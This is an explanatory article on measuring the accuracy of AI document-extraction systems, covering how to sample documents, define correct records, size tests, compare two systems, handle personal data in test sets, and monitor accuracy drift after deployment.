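The company should first decide which documents the result is meant to describe, such as everything that reached the accounts department's mailbox between September and November. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method from the US standards agency NIST for organisations that design their own tests, also starts from the organisation's objectives.

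The company then draws documents at random from everything that arrived, including those that the current system rejected or sent to a person. Leaving these out can make the estimate much too high. Suppose the current system processes 800 of 1,000 documents automatically and gets 98% of them right. It sends the other 200 to a person, and would have got 70% of those right. A sample of only the automatic records in the finance database would give an estimate of about 98%, but accuracy on all incoming documents is 92.4%.

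A random sample of 400 will contain only about eight documents of a type that makes up 2% of the total. If the type matters, the company can draw another 100 documents of that type and score them separately. It then has to weight the type at 2% in the overall score, using the same formula as before.

The test should also match the conditions of real use as far as is practical. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a general principle. It is guidance from NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement whose members include the EU, Japan and the US. For documents, this means keeping photographs as photographs, keeping the stored text in born-digital PDFs, and using the same OCR engine as in production. On RVL-CDIP, changing only the OCR engine changed accuracy by four to eight points.

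If the company uses some of its documents to train a model or write instructions, it should first set aside every document that uses certain templates. The score on those templates then estimates performance on documents from new suppliers. It helps to set aside many templates. In tests on electricity bills, Gómez and Sánchez found that the same templates stayed easy or hard whatever the model's settings, so trying more settings on a few templates would reveal little about the others.

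### Defining a correct record

Scoring whole documents instead of fields can reverse a ranking. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 extraction systems on 100 difficult generated documents. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average F1 of 75.8 but extracted only 13 documents without an error. Google's Gemini CLI, using Argon, had a lower average F1 of 61.8 but extracted 40 without an error. A company that wants to process documents without corrections would probably prefer Gemini CLI, provided the company could catch the failures.

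A time limit can matter just as much. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5.5 got 61 documents completely right under the test's limit of three hours per document, but would have got 51 with a limit of 30 minutes. The definition of a correct record should therefore include a deadline, the required fields and the acceptable formats. A crash or an empty result should count as a failure, as it did in this test.

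People then have to write down the correct values. They should do so without seeing any system's output, because a plausible wrong number is easy to accept. If software compares the answers, someone should check its decisions on a representative sample, as NAAIMES recommends. This is especially important when a language model decides whether two differently written addresses are the same.

### How many documents does the test need?

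Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. If a system gets a share p of n documents right, the standard error is:

standard error = √(p(1 - p) / n)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy. With 400 documents and 95% accuracy, the standard error is 1.09 points, so the interval runs from about 92.9% to 97.1%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many documents.

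| Documents | Margin at 95% accuracy, points | Margin at 80% accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.3 | ±7.8 |
| 400 | ±2.1 | ±3.9 |
| 1,000 | ±1.4 | ±2.5 |
| 1,600 | ±1.1 | ±2.0 |

The margins account for the different documents another random draw would contain. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions, and the second has a wider margin of error. A company needs the wider margin because it wants to know the accuracy on documents it hasn't tested.

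The formula also assumes that the documents are independent. This is reasonable for a random sample if the company expects the same suppliers in the same proportions. But if it wants to forecast accuracy on new suppliers, ten invoices with one template provide much less information than ten with different templates, because the system tends to get either all or none of the invoices that share a template right.

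A user can apply Miller's correction for related questions to documents that share a template. Suppose 400 documents come from 40 templates, ten from each, and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.2. The squared standard error grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, which widens the margin of error from 2.1 to 3.6 points. Miller found a larger effect on a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

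*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for coding benchmarks, whose tasks come from a limited number of software projects. One calculation keeps the mix of projects fixed, which corresponds to a company with a stable set of suppliers. Another lets all the tasks from one project become easier or harder together, which corresponds to a company that keeps adding suppliers.

### Choosing between two systems

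It takes far more documents to tell two good systems apart than to measure one of them. Suppose their true accuracies are 95% and 96%, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. If each system reads its own random sample, the number of documents per system is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.96 × 0.04) / 0.01² ≈ 6,700

That makes about 13,400 documents in total. The company can make the test much more sensitive by giving both systems the same documents, since some pages are hard for both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons because the added sensitivity comes at no extra cost.

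The number of documents needed for a paired test depends on how often exactly one system is right. If only the better system is right on 3% of the documents and only the worse one on 2%, the systems differ on 5% and the test needs about 3,900 documents. If they differ on 3% with the same one-point gap in accuracy, it needs about 2,300. Even if their errors were unrelated, the company would need only one set of 6,700.

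The company doesn't have to label all of these documents. When both systems return the same record, they are both right or both wrong, so people only need to check documents where the records differ. In the example with 3,900 documents, exactly one system is wrong on 5%, and both are wrong on another 2%, where their records may or may not differ. People would therefore check 5% to 7% of the documents, or about 200 to 270. This shows which system is better, but the company still needs a fully labelled sample to measure how accurate either one is.

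Many companies don't need to detect a one-point difference. For a company that receives 5,000 documents a year, that difference would save about 50 corrections, which may not justify the work. A paired test with 400 documents can usually detect a difference of about three points if the systems differ on 5% of documents. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates intervals for paired tests and related items, and reports that a two-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the range of random variation.

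### Why companies rarely publish their documents

A good local test set would be useful to others, but publishing it could expose the personal data of customers and employees. Larson and Leach found sensitive data on 15,956 RVL-CDIP pages, including 12,800 dates of birth and 3,908 home addresses. Resumes were the worst affected. In an earlier sample, 7.7% of the test resumes contained a US Social Security number.

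Automatic detection of sensitive data isn't reliable enough to solve this. Larson and Leach tried four detection tools, but seven of the eleven types of data they were looking for weren't covered by any of them. Presidio, the best at finding Social Security numbers, recognised 97% of the documents that contained one, while Microsoft's tool recognised only 70%. Even a 3% miss rate would leave dozens of these numbers in a collection like RVL-CDIP, so a team of nine people marked the sensitive data by hand.

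The researchers then erased each marked value and printed an invented one of the same type in its place, matching the font, size and slant of the original. For example, a new date kept the original format, and a new postcode fit the state next to it. On 445 resumes, neither these replacements nor black or white boxes over the data changed any of DiT's predicted categories, so this result is no reason to prefer invented values over boxes for classification.

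Replacement values are more useful than black boxes for extraction, because a black box over a date of birth removes the answer the model is supposed to find. But the model then reads a newly printed date instead of the original, which may have been faded or smudged. The classification result doesn't show whether this makes extraction easier. The method also left 3.8% of the marked areas blank, mostly where the data had no standard format, and it didn't replace people's names. A company that publishes customer invoices would probably have to replace names too.

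### Generated documents

Generated documents contain no real customer data, and the program that creates them can record the correct answers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues at LlamaIndex showed six volunteers pairs of pages, one from ExtractBench Pro and one submitted by a real customer, and asked them to pick the customer's page or abstain. The volunteers picked the customer's page 37.9% of the time.

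The paper treats this as a sign of realism because a coin toss would give 50%. The comparison is misleading because abstentions lower the volunteers' score. If they abstained on half the pairs, they would have been right on about three quarters of the rest. The clearest differences were the handwriting, which came from computer fonts, and the missing company logos.

The ExtractBench Pro documents are also much harder than usual. The researchers tested them on several systems and made them harder if the systems did too well, and they acknowledge that the results don't represent ordinary workloads. The best system's 61% therefore doesn't predict what share of a company's invoices would be free of errors.

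Generated tests may not rank models reliably either. *SynthDocBench* (Verma, Mahajan et al., 2026) lists scores for six models on both its generated reports and MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of real long documents. Four of the 15 pairs of models switch order between the two, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.47. The questions in the two benchmarks also differ in kind, so the artificial pages may not be the only cause.

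*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared human-written and generated questions for testing systems that search documents and answer from them. Search settings ranked similarly with both kinds of question, but language models ranked quite differently, perhaps because the generated questions, written by GPT-4o, suited that model's style. A company could reasonably use generated documents to adjust a system it already has, but should be more careful about using them to choose one.

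### Private test sets

A third option is to keep real documents private and publish only the scores. NIST has launched a programme that tests AI models, initially large vision-language models, on unseen data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Developers can't train on documents they never receive, so a high score is less likely to come from memorised answers.

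Outsiders can't check a private test for wrong labels or judge whether its documents resemble their own, so they have to trust whoever runs it. A company running its own test doesn't have this problem, but it may be sending customer documents to a supplier's servers. It should check beforehand whether the supplier stores them or trains on them. It should also adjust the system on other documents, or the test will gradually become too easy.

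### Keeping the estimate up to date

A test result measures performance on documents from a certain period. Later documents may differ because new suppliers use new templates and drivers take photos with new phones. The software can also change, for example when a vendor replaces the model behind its service.

To check whether a score fell because the system changed or because the documents did, a company can keep its original test set and also draw new samples from recent mail. If the score on the original set falls, the system has changed. If only the score on the recent documents falls, the documents have probably become harder.

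Reweighting can show how large a drop to expect when the document mix changes. If the share of photographs rises from 10% to 40%, TeleOCR's expected score on PureDocBench's scale falls by 5.4 points and Gemini 3.6 Flash's by 1.3. A much larger drop would suggest that something else is wrong, such as a new scanning app that compresses images too heavily.

Companies often have too few labels, or known correct answers, to measure current accuracy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists missing labels among the main obstacles. Labels can be late, expensive or unavailable. Staff produce some when they correct doubtful invoices, but only for the documents the system sends them, so the company also has to check a random sample of the records that were processed without review.

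Several methods estimate accuracy without new labels. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adjusts a model's confidence separately for each category and uses the result to estimate accuracy or F1. However, confidence can stop tracking accuracy when the data change, as *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out. Agreement between predictions is also unreliable, because it can rise even when the predictions are consistently wrong. These estimates can prompt an extra check, but a steady estimate is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

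Checking small samples regularly is more dependable, though slow. Suppose a system is 95% accurate, and each month the company checks 100 random documents and investigates if it finds ten or more wrong records. Chance alone would trigger an unnecessary investigation about once in three years. If accuracy fell to 90%, a single month's sample would trigger an investigation only 55% of the time. Combining three months of samples, and investigating if at least 23 of the 300 records are wrong, would catch the drop more than 90% of the time.

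Rao and colleagues found no settled answer to how often a company should test. A monthly sample may be enough for a stable set of suppliers, but an extra test makes sense after any change of model, OCR engine or scanning app. The company can also count new templates, photographs and failed arithmetic checks every day without labelling anything, and draw a new sample when one of these numbers jumps.
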